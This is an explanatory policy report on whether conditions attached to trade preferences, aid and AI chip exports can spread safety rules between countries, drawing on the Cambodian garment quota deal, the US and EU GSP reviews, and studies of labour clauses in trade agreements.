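# Can Conditions on Trade and Aid Spread AI Safety Rules Between Countries?

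## What does it mean to make trade or aid conditional?

On 20 January 1999 the United States and Cambodia signed an agreement on trade in clothing. It capped Cambodia's clothing exports to the United States but offered to raise the cap if Cambodia's garment factories complied with the country's own labour code and the core international labour standards. This is conditionality, which means giving, keeping or withdrawing a benefit depending on whether another government meets stated requirements. The United States began tying some of its lower import duties for poorer countries to labour rights in 1984, the European Union attaches similar conditions on human rights and the environment, and aid donors have asked for progress on democracy. More recently, some analysts have proposed giving countries access to advanced AI chips in return for laws that guard against serious harm from AI systems.

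The Cambodian deal shows most of what can go right or wrong with such a bargain. Cambodia had almost no clothing exports in 1994 and nearly half a billion dollars' worth by 1998. By then American textile firms wanted limits on those imports, and American labour groups had petitioned their government about abuses in the factories. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2005) describes how the negotiators linked the two demands. The two governments met twice a year to set goals, and the American government then decided whether Cambodia had earned a larger quota.

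Cambodia's own inspectors were not trusted to supply the evidence. Civil servants earned about $28 a month on average, when the minimum wage in garment factories was $45, and bribes were common. So the governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, which had never inspected workplaces before. Its monitors checked factories against a list of 156 items, returned some months later, and reported publicly, by name, which factories had fixed which problems.

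The ILO's *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001) gives the original maximum bonus as 14 per cent a year. The American trade office raised it to 18 per cent when it renewed the deal, according to USTR's *U.S.-Cambodian Textile Agreement Links Increasing Trade with Improving Workers' Rights* (2002). Cambodia received 9 per cent for each of 2000, 2001 and 2002, then 12 and 18 per cent for the next two years. Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million and judges the experiment largely a success, but was an insider, serving as the State Department's senior official for international labour affairs until 2002. In The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*, however, the head of Cambodia's garment manufacturers called 9 per cent "not a worthwhile increase". His members had hoped for 30 per cent.

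### Forms of conditionality

A supplier can require the change before it provides anything, as the EU does with countries that want to join, or it can grant access first and then threaten to withdraw it. The Cambodian deal put the condition before the benefit every year. Conduct in one year determined the bonus for the next, so there was always a reason to keep meeting the condition.

The supplier also chooses whether to offer a reward, which would leave the partner better off than before, or threaten a penalty, which would leave it worse off. The EU has used both within its Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP), which lowers import duties for poorer countries without asking for lower duties in return. ECDPM's *EU trade policies* gives an example of each. In 2014 the EU promoted the Philippines to GSP+, a tier for countries that ratify and apply listed conventions, which raised the number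 of Philippine products entering duty-free from 2,442 to 6,274. In 2010 it had removed Sri Lanka from the same tier for failing to carry out three UN human rights conventions.

Those were unilateral decisions. ECDPM argues that conditions work less well in a treaty. World trade rules require the parties to a trade agreement to abolish duties on substantially all their trade with each other. Once they have done so, the EU has no further tariff cut to offer as a reward, and suspending the agreement would hurt European firms as well. Under a unilateral scheme, the giver can still adjust the benefit, but it can also withdraw the benefit for reasons that have nothing to do with the condition. The Cambodian arrangement fell between the two, because both governments signed it but one of them decided on the bonus.

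### The bargain as a formula

In each of these forms the partner government chooses between complying and taking its chances. Let V be the value of access, A the value of the outside option (what the partner can get from another supplier or donor if it refuses the condition), C the cost of compliance, and p the chance that the supplier both detects a breach and punishes it. A government that complies ends up with V − C. A government that breaches the condition keeps V with probability 1 − p and falls back on A with probability p. Complying is the better deal when

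V − C > (1 − p)V + pA,

which simplifies to

**p(V − A) > C.**

If V = 100, A = 60, C = 30 and p = 0.2, then p(V − A) is 0.2 × 40 = 8. This is less than the cost of 30, so the government does not comply. If there is no other supplier, so that A = 0, and p rises to 0.5, then p(V − A) rises to 50 and the government complies. Either change alone would raise p(V − A) only to 20. With A still at 60, the government would comply only if it put the chance of punishment above 75 per cent.

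The inequality is a simplified version of the "external incentives model", which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had used to explain why formerly communist countries adopted EU rules before joining. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) revisits the model a decade later and finds that the credibility of both the threat and the promise matters most. The inequality assumes that a government that complies is certain to get access. If it gets access only with probability q, and otherwise falls back on A, the left side shrinks to (p + q − 1)(V − A). In the favourable example above, a fall in q from 1 to 0.8 cuts the left side from 50 to 30, which only just matches the cost. The less a strong supplier needs its partner, the easier it is to believe its threat to withhold access, but the harder it is to believe its promise to grant it.

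Developing countries probably have better alternatives to accepting conditions than they once did. Koch (2015), in *A Typology of Political Conditionality Beyond Aid*, observes that they increasingly have other partners and more money of their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread, and a government whose companies can buy smuggled chips also has less to lose by refusing terms.

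A published threat is little evidence of how likely it is to be carried out. *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home* (Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci, 2018) studied the American GSP programme, which requires countries to be "taking steps" on worker rights. In 2011 a standard index rated 35 of 106 beneficiaries as severe violators. Suspension was often threatened but rarely imposed.

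The cost C depends on how much the rule requires. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, assume that a punishment must hurt a violator at least as much as the violation gained it, and model two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both to a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the pay-offs they assumed, but it holds more generally that a demanding rule needs more enforcement than an easy one. Excellent compliance may therefore mean only that the rules required little.

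The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats a government as one person with one set of costs, but a minister may want the access while a coalition partner, a court or a powerful industry may be able to block the changes required to get it. In Cambodia, the bonus went to the whole country while each factory paid for its own improvements. At first, monitoring was voluntary, so a factory could stay out and still share in the larger quota. The government later reserved export quota for factories that took part. Some governments are willing to meet the conditions but lack the inspectors or the money.

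Pride matters too. A government might turn down terms that would benefit it because accepting them looks like submission. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) quotes an industry source's worry that a separate chip allowance for each country would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusts each one. C can also be negative, because leaders who already want a reform may welcome an outside demand that helps them push it past opponents at home. The inequality then holds even when p is zero.

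### A law, its enforcement and the harm

Saying that a condition "worked" can mean that the partner passed a law, that it enforced the law, or that the harm the law was meant to reduce became less common. Studies often switch between these meanings.

Cambodia adopted a modern labour code in 1997, with ILO help, before anyone offered it a quota bonus, so the bonus did not produce the law. But the code could have little effect, because the government had never issued many of the regulations it depended on, including the procedure by which a union proves that it represents a factory's workers, and the arbitration council the code provided for did not exist. The twice-yearly talks with Washington moved both the regulations and the council forward. In its first ten months, the new council took 28 cases and resolved 85 per cent of the disputes.

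Factory working conditions improved unevenly. Of the factories that ILO monitors inspected a second time, 61 per cent had made between one-third and two-thirds of the suggested corrections, and about 8 per cent had made more. Almost 95 per cent had acted on at least some of the advice about wages, but about a quarter had made none of the corrections on the freedom to form unions. These figures count corrected items on a checklist, which are closely related to harm but don't directly measure injuries or unpaid wages.

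Researchers studying EU enlargement also worried about the gap between law and practice. After 2004 the new member states broke single-market rules less often than most old members, but sceptics suspected that they had passed the required laws without applying them. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that studies of how countries apply EU directives have not found the new members generally worse at it. Whether such a gap exists therefore has to be checked case by case. For AI, that would mean checking whether a statute requires testing before release, whether a regulator has the staff and powers to see that developers test, and whether serious incidents become less frequent.

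### The selection effect

If countries that accept a labour clause treat workers better than countries that refuse one, the clause may have changed their conduct. It may also be that the countries willing to sign would have treated workers well anyway. This is called a selection effect, and in that case it would be a mistake to credit the clause with their good behaviour.

Governments tend to choose treaties they can keep, so high compliance does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with school orchestras. A board member wants to know whether a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals has done any damage. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras with less practice choose easier pieces, such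 as Haydn rather than Mahler.

The best-known dispute over the size of the problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) concludes that the promise itself has little effect after accounting for what led states to make it. Part of the evidence is that, in data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, the share of eventual signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The Fund was encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

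Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that a government may start complying early because it plans to sign. They also ran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection. The correction lowered the estimated effect from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points for countries with a restriction still in place, and from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries a year past their last restriction, though the margin of error around the 12.9 figure includes zero. This suggests that selection accounts for some of the treaty's estimated effect, but not all of it.

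Early reform is especially likely under conditionality, because the reward is meant to make governments change before they receive it. A study that measures change only from the signing of an agreement will miss reforms made before then, while one that starts earlier may count reforms that would have happened anyway.

Researchers have several ways of estimating the difference. Matching compares each country that accepted a condition with one that did not but was similar beforehand on everything the researcher can measure. An instrumental variable is an outside factor that affects the outcome only by making a country more likely to accept the condition, so the differences in acceptance it produces are unrelated to the country's own intentions. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of the same name, which weights unaffected countries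 so that their combined earlier trend runs parallel to that of the affected ones. The method also gives most weight to the earlier years that best predict the later ones, then compares how the two groups changed afterwards.

None of these methods fully solves the problem. Matching cannot adjust for unobserved differences in political will. Instruments are hard to find, and Simmons and Hopkins complain that von Stein gave no reason to think the variables used as instruments affected restrictions only through signing. The choice of method can also change the estimate substantially. When Arkhangelsky and colleagues re-estimated the effect of a Californian tobacco tax on yearly cigarette sales per person, an ordinary before-and-after comparison with other states gave a drop of 27.4 packs, while their own method gave 13.4. Small samples, which are normal in research on trade agreements, add to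 these problems. In *Small Samples and Short Panels*, Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026) simulated policy studies with only five observations per place before the policy began. With a single affected place, the new method's margins of error became roughly accurate once there were at least 25 comparison places.

### Three kinds of condition on AI

Winter-Levy's survey of the American debate, which draws on dozens of interviews, lists a wide range of possible aims for conditions on access to AI chips or computing power.

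Some conditions require safety rules, which are legal duties meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. For example, a buyer country might have to make its companies report AI incidents or protect the weights of advanced models (the trained parameters, which a thief would copy). Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have argued for using export licences and computing deals in this way.

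Other rules are diversion rules, which are meant to stop chips or computing power from reaching a barred country or user, whatever the AI is used for. A national registry of advanced chips would show whether the chips are still where the seller sent them. A know-your-customer check requires a data centre to find out who is renting its machines.

The other conditions are commercial or diplomatic. Washington might ask another government to distance itself from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Or it might ask for money, as in the "15% cut for a license" arrangement on chip sales, which the think tank CEPA compares to colonial oil concessions.

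These categories can overlap. A know-your-customer check that also covers what the customer is computing begins to serve safety, and good data-centre security keeps out both spies and criminals. A single measure can also have several aims. The AI diffusion rule, a chip-export regulation published in the last days of the Biden administration, was meant to control the technology, promote American products and create leverage for deals between countries, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration soon moved to repeal it.

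The sorting still matters because a country could satisfy every diversion rule on the list without requiring anyone to test a model. The supplier also has its own reasons to police diversion and collect payment, and probably fewer to check on a foreign safety regulator, so p is likely to differ between the kinds of condition. All the conditions also rely on the same leverage. If losing access is the only penalty for breaking any of them, their costs add up on the right side of the inequality while the left side does not change. In the favourable example, where the left side is 50, if diversion and diplomatic terms cost the partner 35, the safety rules would have to cost less than 15.

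## Did the threat of losing tariff preferences improve labour and human rights?

The United States and the EU have attached rights conditions to their tariff preferences for decades, leaving a record of threats, reforms and suspensions to study. US and EU officials say the threat of losing these preferences has improved labour laws. Statistical studies are less encouraging, mainly because a government that breaks the conditions is very unlikely to lose any preferences.

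### The American review

The 1984 law that added worker rights to the American GSP lists freedom of association, collective bargaining, a ban on forced labour, a minimum working age, and acceptable wages, hours and safety. A country need only be "taking steps" towards these rights. Congress never defined that phrase, so officials have wide discretion to decide whether a country qualifies.

A case usually begins with a petition from a union or a human rights group. The committee of officials that runs the reviews, under the US Trade Representative, can also open a case itself. It reviewed every beneficiary in 1985 but has since relied almost entirely on petitions from outsiders. Hafner-Burton and colleagues count 180 labour petitions against 56 countries. The AFL-CIO (the main American union federation) and the International Labor Rights Forum filed more than three-quarters of them, alone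 or with others. The committee accepts roughly half of petitions, then collects comments and holds hearings. It can then find that the country is taking steps, extend the review into the next year, suspend the benefits or remove the country permanently.

Tobin and Busch's *Developing Countries’ Utilization of GSP* lists Nicaragua and Paraguay (1987), Chile (1988), Sudan (1991), Belarus (2000), Bangladesh (2013) and Thailand (2019 and 2020) among the countries suspended from GSP over worker rights. The potential loss varies widely between countries. Around 2010, GSP covered 86 per cent of Armenia's exports to the United States, but in 2016 it covered about 6 per cent of American imports from all beneficiaries. A suspension can also trigger cuts in American aid, military assistance and investment guarantees.

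### The European tiers

The EU's scheme has three levels. Standard GSP removes duties on goods the EU lists as non-sensitive and reduces them on others, generally by 3.5 percentage points. GSP+ removes most of the duties that remain on listed goods. Everything But Arms removes duties on all goods except weapons for every country the United Nations classes as least developed.

A country has to apply for GSP+. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026), it must depend on a narrow range of exports, have ratified every convention on the EU's list, submit a plan for applying them and accept regular monitoring, with at least one visit every three years. Everything But Arms has no such entry test. Its members already pay the lowest duties the EU offers, so the EU can punish them by withdrawing preferences but has no lower duties to offer as a reward.

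The Commission can open a case against a GSP+ country merely on a reasonable doubt that the country is keeping its promises, and the country then has to prove that it is. For other beneficiaries, the usual ground is a serious and systematic violation of the conventions' principles. In those cases the Commission monitors the country for six months and has up to six more to decide, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after that. The first extra duty can come a year and a half after the opening notice. A new emergency procedure shortens this to about eight months.

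The 2026 regulation also adds to the list of conventions the ILO's convention on labour inspection, which requires a country to maintain an inspectorate and not just a labour code. It also lets the EU withdraw preferences from countries that refuse to take back their own migrants, though for the least developed countries this begins only in 2029. The migration condition is unrelated to labour rights but relies on the same threat of losing preferences. A government that expects to lose its preferences over migration has less reason to spend money on inspectors.

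Developing countries have long objected to such conditions. In 2002 India brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), *EC – Tariff Preferences*, over extra tariff cuts that the EU gave twelve countries, including Pakistan, as a reward for fighting the drug trade. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2004 that a country granting preferences may treat developing countries differently, provided that, in the words Tobin and Busch quote, "identical treatment is available to all similarly-situated GSP beneficiaries". The drug scheme failed that test because the EU had named the twelve countries and published no criteria for others to join. GSP+, which the EU introduced in 2005, is open to any country that meets its published terms. The judges did not forbid conditions as such, though they did not rule on labour conditions directly because India had dropped that part of its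 complaint.

### Where the two programmes stand

The American programme lapsed at the end of 2020 and has not been renewed. CSIS's *Retooling U.S. Trade to Meet the China Challenge* counts 14 earlier renewals, and the Congressional Research Service's *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA)* (2026) still described the programme as expired in August 2026. A trade law firm's briefing, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *GSP Could Aid China De-Risking Strategy, Lawmakers Say*, attributed the delay to disagreement over whether and how far to reform the programme, including proposals for new human rights and environmental criteria. If so, the effort to strengthen the conditions helped delay the return of the tariff preferences that give countries a reason to meet them.

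The worker-rights condition still applies on a smaller scale. To qualify for AGOA, the preference programme for sub-Saharan Africa, a country must also meet the GSP criteria, and the president decides every year which countries qualify. For 2026, 33 countries do. A funding law has extended AGOA to the end of 2028, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*.

The EU's scheme is more secure. Its new version starts on 1 January 2027 and covers 65 countries for ten years, and Everything But Arms continues with no end date, according to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026).

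### Success stories and a statistical test

In October 2020 the US Trade Representative renewed the preferences of Georgia and Uzbekistan, citing improvements in worker rights, and offered the decision as evidence that the programme raises labour standards. Less than three months later the programme expired, and both countries lost their preferences, as did every other country in it. In the compliance formula, the risk of such a lapse lowers q, the chance that a government that complies gets what it was promised.

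Tobin and Busch collect other official claims. One is that Thailand took steps on several rights during six years of American reviews, and another is that Indonesia changed labour laws that the United States had criticised since the early 1990s. The European Commission credits its own scheme with Bolivia's decision to raise the minimum working age to 14, Paraguay's promise to end child labour by 2024, and a fall in child labour in Sri Lanka from 16 to 1 per cent of total employment. Only the Sri Lankan claim reports a change in the harm itself, rather than laws, promises or "steps". None of the claims rests on a comparison with countries that faced no threat. Thailand is also a doubtful success because the United States later suspended benefits there over worker rights.

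Tobin and Busch looked for the effect of the threat in the behaviour of exporters. To get duty-free access under GSP, a firm has to file audited paperwork with each shipment, keep records for five years, watch yearly limits on how much its country may sell, and show that at least 35 per cent of the product's value comes from local materials and processing. Many firms choose to pay the normal duty instead, and on average only about 60 per cent of eligible trade uses the preference.

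If the threat of suspension is real, exporters in countries with poor labour rights risk rearranging their supply chains to meet the local-content rule and then losing the preference because of something their government did. Before using the preference, they should therefore want a larger margin (the gap between the normal duty and zero) than exporters in countries that respect labour rights.

The data cover American imports by country, product and year from 1997 to 2011, with 206,845 observations in the main analysis. In simplified form, the model is

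utilisation = β₁ × margin + β₂ × rights + β₃ × (margin × rights) + controls,

where utilisation is the share of eligible imports that claimed the preference, and rights is a score from 0 (severely restricted) to 2 (fully protected). The controls include fixed effects, which remove any constant difference between countries, products or years. The prediction was that β₂ would be positive and β₃ negative, so that the margin would matter less where rights were secure.

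As expected, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with roughly one extra point of utilisation. A one-point improvement in labour rights was associated with only about 0.1 extra points. Neither that estimate nor the interaction coefficient, β₃, was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tobin and Busch then ran 134 versions of the model with different controls, methods and political measures. Labour rights were insignificant in 90 per cent of them and the interaction in 86 per cent. The exceptions left out country or year fixed effects, which would be an unusual choice for trade data.

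They conclude that the result casts serious doubt on whether GSP improves labour standards. This seems too strong. The test measures whether exporters behave as though suspension were likely, and labour standards are an input to the model, not the outcome. Exporters apparently don't behave that way, but there could be several reasons. They may expect their government to give in at the last moment, in which case the threat would be working very well. Firms also pay some of the costs shipment by shipment, and would lose little of that money if the preference disappeared. And because of the country fixed effects, the estimate depends on changes within each country over time, but a score with three levels may not change often.

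The null result is better evidence about p, the chance that a breach leads to punishment. Tobin and Busch suggest that the US government may not be making access conditional on worker rights, and that exporters may know it. Alternatively, American companies that depend on cheap imports may be strong enough to block a suspension. Under either explanation, p is small. Tobin and Busch also expect the programme's influence to fade as more countries obtain low duties through negotiated agreements, some of which have hard clauses of their own.

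### Who gets punished

Direct counts also suggest that p is small. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that about 5 per cent of beneficiaries are under review and fewer than 1 per cent are fully sanctioned. In *Politicized Trade*, Gassebner and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan (2017) report a higher suspension rate of 7 per cent of all country-years, but this includes some cases unrelated to labour.

About a third of rated beneficiaries had severe violations in 2011. If every suspended country came from that third, a severe violator's chance of being under suspension in a given year would be about 3 per cent on the lower count and 21 per cent on the higher. In the earlier example, where access was worth 40 more than the outside option, those odds would justify reforms costing up to 1.2 or 8.4, but the reform cost 30. This may be why so many of the success stories involve new laws, since passing a law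 is usually cheaper than enforcing it.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues followed 150 countries from 1986 to 2012 to test whether the punishment at least falls on the right ones. A country whose violations were one standard deviation worse than average was about twice as likely to be under review as a country one standard deviation better than average, and more than four times as likely to be suspended. Developing countries have often suspected that rights conditions are a pretext for keeping out competitors. Countries that sold many goods in competition with vulnerable American industries did face more reviews, but they faced no more suspensions, and a poor rights record did not count more heavily against them than against others. So p rises with the severity of the violation, but from a very low base.

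Officials can also remove a single product from a single country's benefits. They do this mainly when the country supplies more than half of American imports of the product, or when its sales pass a set value, which was $175 million in 2016. From 2002 to 2009 these exclusions covered about $6.5 billion of trade a year. Suspensions over rights covered $216 million, about a thirtieth as much. Worker rights had no detectable effect on the value of the products excluded. This weakens the promise of keeping benefits for good treatment of workers more than the threat of losing them for bad treatment, because a government can treat its workers well and still lose duty-free access for its best export if that export exceeds one of the limits.

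Political friendship with the United States also matters. Gassebner and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan measured how often each country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly and compared this with its treatment under the worker-rights review between 1985 and 2012. They found no consistent link between voting and the chance of an investigation, but countries that voted with the United States more often were much less likely to be suspended. In the full sample, moving from never to always voting with the United States lowered the probability of suspension by 17 to 27 percentage points. Among countries that had been investigated at some point, the reduction was up to 93 points.

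No real country moves that far. One standard deviation in voting is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which in the main estimate corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points in the suspension rate. That is still large compared with the average rate of 7 per cent.

In their example from 1992, Syria was under suspension, while Guatemala and El Salvador were under investigation but kept their benefits. Syria scored 0.79 on an index of freedom from slave labour, where higher is better, against 0.41 and 0.46 for the other two, but it had voted with the United States about half as often. Suspension could partly explain the votes, because a government may vote against Washington in anger at losing its benefits. The study uses the previous year's votes to guard against this, but it also counts every year of a long suspension, so the country may already have been suspended when it cast those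 votes. Hafner-Burton and colleagues nevertheless find the same tendency with a different measure of UN voting.

This means that p varies between countries. A government friendly to the United States can expect an investigation to end without penalty even if conditions in its factories are bad. A government under threat may also find it easier to change its votes at the United Nations than its labour law.

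### Bangladesh and Cambodia

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Two months later the United States suspended Bangladesh's GSP tariff preferences. But Congress had excluded most clothing, by far Bangladesh's largest export, from GSP from the start to protect American producers, so the garment factories lost almost nothing. A threat to withhold AI chips would be better targeted in this respect, because it would affect the companies that use the chips to train or run models.

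Bangladesh did make changes. Tobin and Busch cite official accounts that the American threat led to an agreement under which Canada and the ILO took part in monitoring, and that the EU's preferences pushed the country towards labour law reform. The EU's threat was probably the stronger, since Everything But Arms does cover clothing, but the EU never carried it out. Separately, many Western clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions to have factories inspected for fire and structural dangers. Because these pressures coincided, it is hard to say how much the American suspension achieved. The United States had not restored the benefits by the time the whole programme lapsed.

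In Cambodia, by contrast, the penalty did reach the main export industry. In 2020 the EU withdrew preferences on about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, including some clothing and footwear. Tobin and Busch describe the dispute as mostly about worker rights and repeat a claim that it led the government to revise its laws. However, the Commission's formal case concerned civil and political rights, after a Cambodian court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

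That made C, the cost of compliance, very high, because the government would have had to let its rivals compete for power. The penalty was smaller than "a fifth of exports" suggests, because Cambodia could still sell the goods if importers paid the normal duty. At 12 per cent, a typical EU rate for clothing, the duty would equal about 2.4 per cent of the value of all Cambodian exports to the EU, though buyers who moved their orders elsewhere would add to the loss. In June 2026 the European Union kept the withdrawal in place because the reasons for it were "still valid". The government still did not comply, even though p had already reached 1.

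Cambodia had responded much better twenty years earlier, when the United States offered larger clothing quotas in return for better factory conditions. That deal is usually judged the most successful of the three, with good reason. The bonus went to the industry with the problems. It came in yearly instalments of different sizes, so American officials could reward partial progress instead of having to choose between suspending a country and doing nothing. ILO inspectors supplied evidence from inside the factories, whereas an American GSP review depends largely on what petitioners and governments choose to submit. The demands were also fairly easy for the government to meet, because Cambodia already had a modern labour code and the deal did not require the ruling party to risk losing office.

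The quota was also worth more than a tariff cut. A firm that loses a tariff preference can pay the duty and keep selling, but once a quota is full, it cannot sell any more. An export licence for AI chips works more like the quota, because without it the seller cannot legally ship.

Part of the deal's reputation may come from how well the ILO documented it. But the inspections had no comparison group, and foreign buyers who cared about their reputations might have demanded some of the same repairs without any bonus.

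The arrangement could not last because it depended on quotas that rich countries had already agreed to abolish. The ILO kept inspecting Cambodian factories after the quotas ended at the start of 2005, but the United States no longer had any extra quota to offer.

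## Did rights and labour clauses in trade agreements change practice?

Neither Cambodia's quota bonus nor the American tariff preferences lasted. A trade agreement usually has no end date, and a government that abandons one loses access to the partner's market, so a condition written into it should last longer. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) traces the use of labour conditions in trade agreements to NAFTA, the 1992 agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which had a side agreement on labour. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) counts 351 regional trade agreements signed between 1995 and 2021, 102 of them with labour provisions.

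A government that breaks the rights or labour terms of a trade agreement can lose its trade benefits if the clause is hard, but not if it is soft. Several studies find that hard clauses lead governments to ratify labour conventions or improve their labour laws. There is much less evidence that they reduce torture or change what happens in workplaces. The best-known positive result shrank almost to zero when other researchers compared similar countries, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

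### Less repression under hard clauses

*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton 2005) distinguishes two ways an agreement could change how a government treats its people. It could persuade officials that torture is wrong, but this is slow because people who use terror to stay in power have good reasons not to be persuaded. Or it could coerce them. A government that still wants to repress its opponents may stop if the trade it would lose is worth more to it. Human rights treaties and soft clauses can only persuade, so Hafner-Burton expected only hard clauses to reduce repression.

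The test covers 176 states between 1976 and 2002. It uses a five-point scale of political terror, which coders derive from Amnesty International's annual reports. At level 1, torture is rare. At level 4, killings, disappearances and torture are routine but mainly target people active in politics. At level 5, they threaten everyone. The model predicts a state's level from its level the year before, whether it belonged to a hard or a soft agreement, and how many of two major UN human rights treaties it had ratified. The controls include democracy, income, trade and population density.

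The coefficient on hard agreements is −0.255, with a standard error of 0.12. The model is an ordered logit, which is designed for outcomes that form a ranking, so the coefficient is a change in log odds. Since e^−0.255 is about 0.77, a state in a hard agreement has about 23 per cent lower odds of ending the next year above any given level of terror. Hafner-Burton also converts the result into probabilities. For an otherwise average state now at level 4, the probabilities for next year are:

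| Level next year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard agreement | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Hard agreement | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The chance of any improvement rises from 0.44 to 0.51. If the agreement causes this increase, about seven more in every hundred states at this level would improve in a given year, most of them by a single step.

Hafner-Burton concludes that soft clauses and human rights treaties have no significant effect. The estimate for treaties is close to zero, but the estimate for soft clauses is −0.265, slightly larger than for hard ones. It misses the usual threshold for significance only because its standard error is larger, at 0.16, perhaps because soft agreements were half as common in the data. On a separate measure of civil liberties, hard clauses look better than soft ones (−0.303 against −0.197), but the gap is well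 within the margins of error. The study therefore offers some evidence that repression falls under hard clauses, but very little that it falls further than under soft ones.

The study is also mostly about Europe, since only 12 per cent of the states in hard agreements had no trade agreement with the EU. The estimate barely changes, to −0.241, after controlling for the number of agreements each state shared with the EU. Hafner-Burton's definition of a trade agreement also includes unilateral tariff preferences, so the result does not isolate the effect of a clause in a treaty that both sides negotiated.

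Enforcement was selective too. The United States gave Côte d'Ivoire preferential access in return for modest steps on workers' rights, including support for a plan to tackle child labour on cocoa farms, while the government and rebels were committing serious abuses of civil and political rights. In other cases, Hafner-Burton writes, the conditions failed because Zimbabwe gave up the benefits rather than reform, and because China's and Russia's partners lacked the will to press their demands.

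### Clauses where nobody needs them

Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, object that this comparison ignores how governments come to sign hard clauses. A government that expects to go on torturing people would be unwise to accept a clause that could shut it out of its export market if it could get the same tariff cuts without one. Its partner would not want the clause either, because it would later have to choose between losing trade and visibly ignoring a breach. Both sides should therefore agree to hard clauses only when they expect never to use them. This is an unusually strong form of the selection effect, because governments decide whether to join the treaty and also design it around how they expect to behave.

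Spilker and Böhmelt could not obtain Hafner-Burton's data, so they built their own dataset, covering 249 agreements and 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. They first ran a model close to the original on the years up to 2002 and got a similar result, a coefficient of −0.377 with a standard error of 0.162. They then matched each of the 1,377 country-years under a hard clause with a country-year that had no such clause but was similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. Across these 2,754 observations, the coefficient was −0.058.

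This considerably weakens Hafner-Burton's case, but it does not show that hard clauses do nothing. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.250, so its 95 per cent range runs from about −0.55 to +0.43, which includes both zero and the original −0.255. The matched model also leaves out the previous year's repression, which the replication included. Even before matching, Spilker and Böhmelt's own version of the model gave an estimate of only borderline statistical significance (−0.318, with a standard error of 0.193).

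The matching may also have removed some of the effect it was meant to isolate. Spilker and Böhmelt matched countries on how democratic each had been one year earlier, even for years long after an agreement began. Suppose a clause made a country more democratic, and democracy then reduced torture. The matching would pair that country with one that was equally democratic for other reasons, so the comparison would not count the improvement as an effect of the clause.

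Their main example is a pair of EU agreements, which they date to 2003. Chile, already a democracy, accepted a hard clause, while Egypt, they write, got a treaty that did not mention human rights. However, the second article of Egypt's treaty makes respect for human rights an "essential element". The treaty is also one of the Euro-Mediterranean Association Agreements, which Hafner-Burton gives as an example of hard standards. So a repressive government did sign a hard clause. Egypt may well have been looking ahead, as the theory requires, but it probably foresaw weak enforcement rather than its own good behaviour, and perhaps signed for that reason.

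Later researchers also doubt that governments choose their clauses so carefully. *Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that about a third of trade agreements copy at least 80 per cent of their text from an earlier one. It argues that developing countries have little say over the rights provisions. But a country can still refuse the whole agreement, and a rich partner can choose which countries to approach.

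### Reform before the signature

Even if the countries that sign hard clauses already treat people better, the clause may be part of the reason. *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (Kim 2012) studied American trading partners between 1982 and 2005. According to Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's summary, it found that countries were more likely to strengthen labour protection before they ratified an agreement with the United States than after it took effect. If a country reforms in order to qualify, its improvements are already in place when it signs. Matching it at that point with a country that treats people equally well but faced no such demand would then miss the demand's effect.

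Timing alone cannot show whether an agreement caused reforms, because a government already planning them might seek an agreement for that reason. The pattern also seems to depend on who offers the agreement. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso describe a study of the EU's partners by Postnikov and Bastiaens, which found that labour standards improved mainly after signature. They suggest that American agreements rely on sanctions and economic incentives, while the EU relies more on dialogue and support for institutions.

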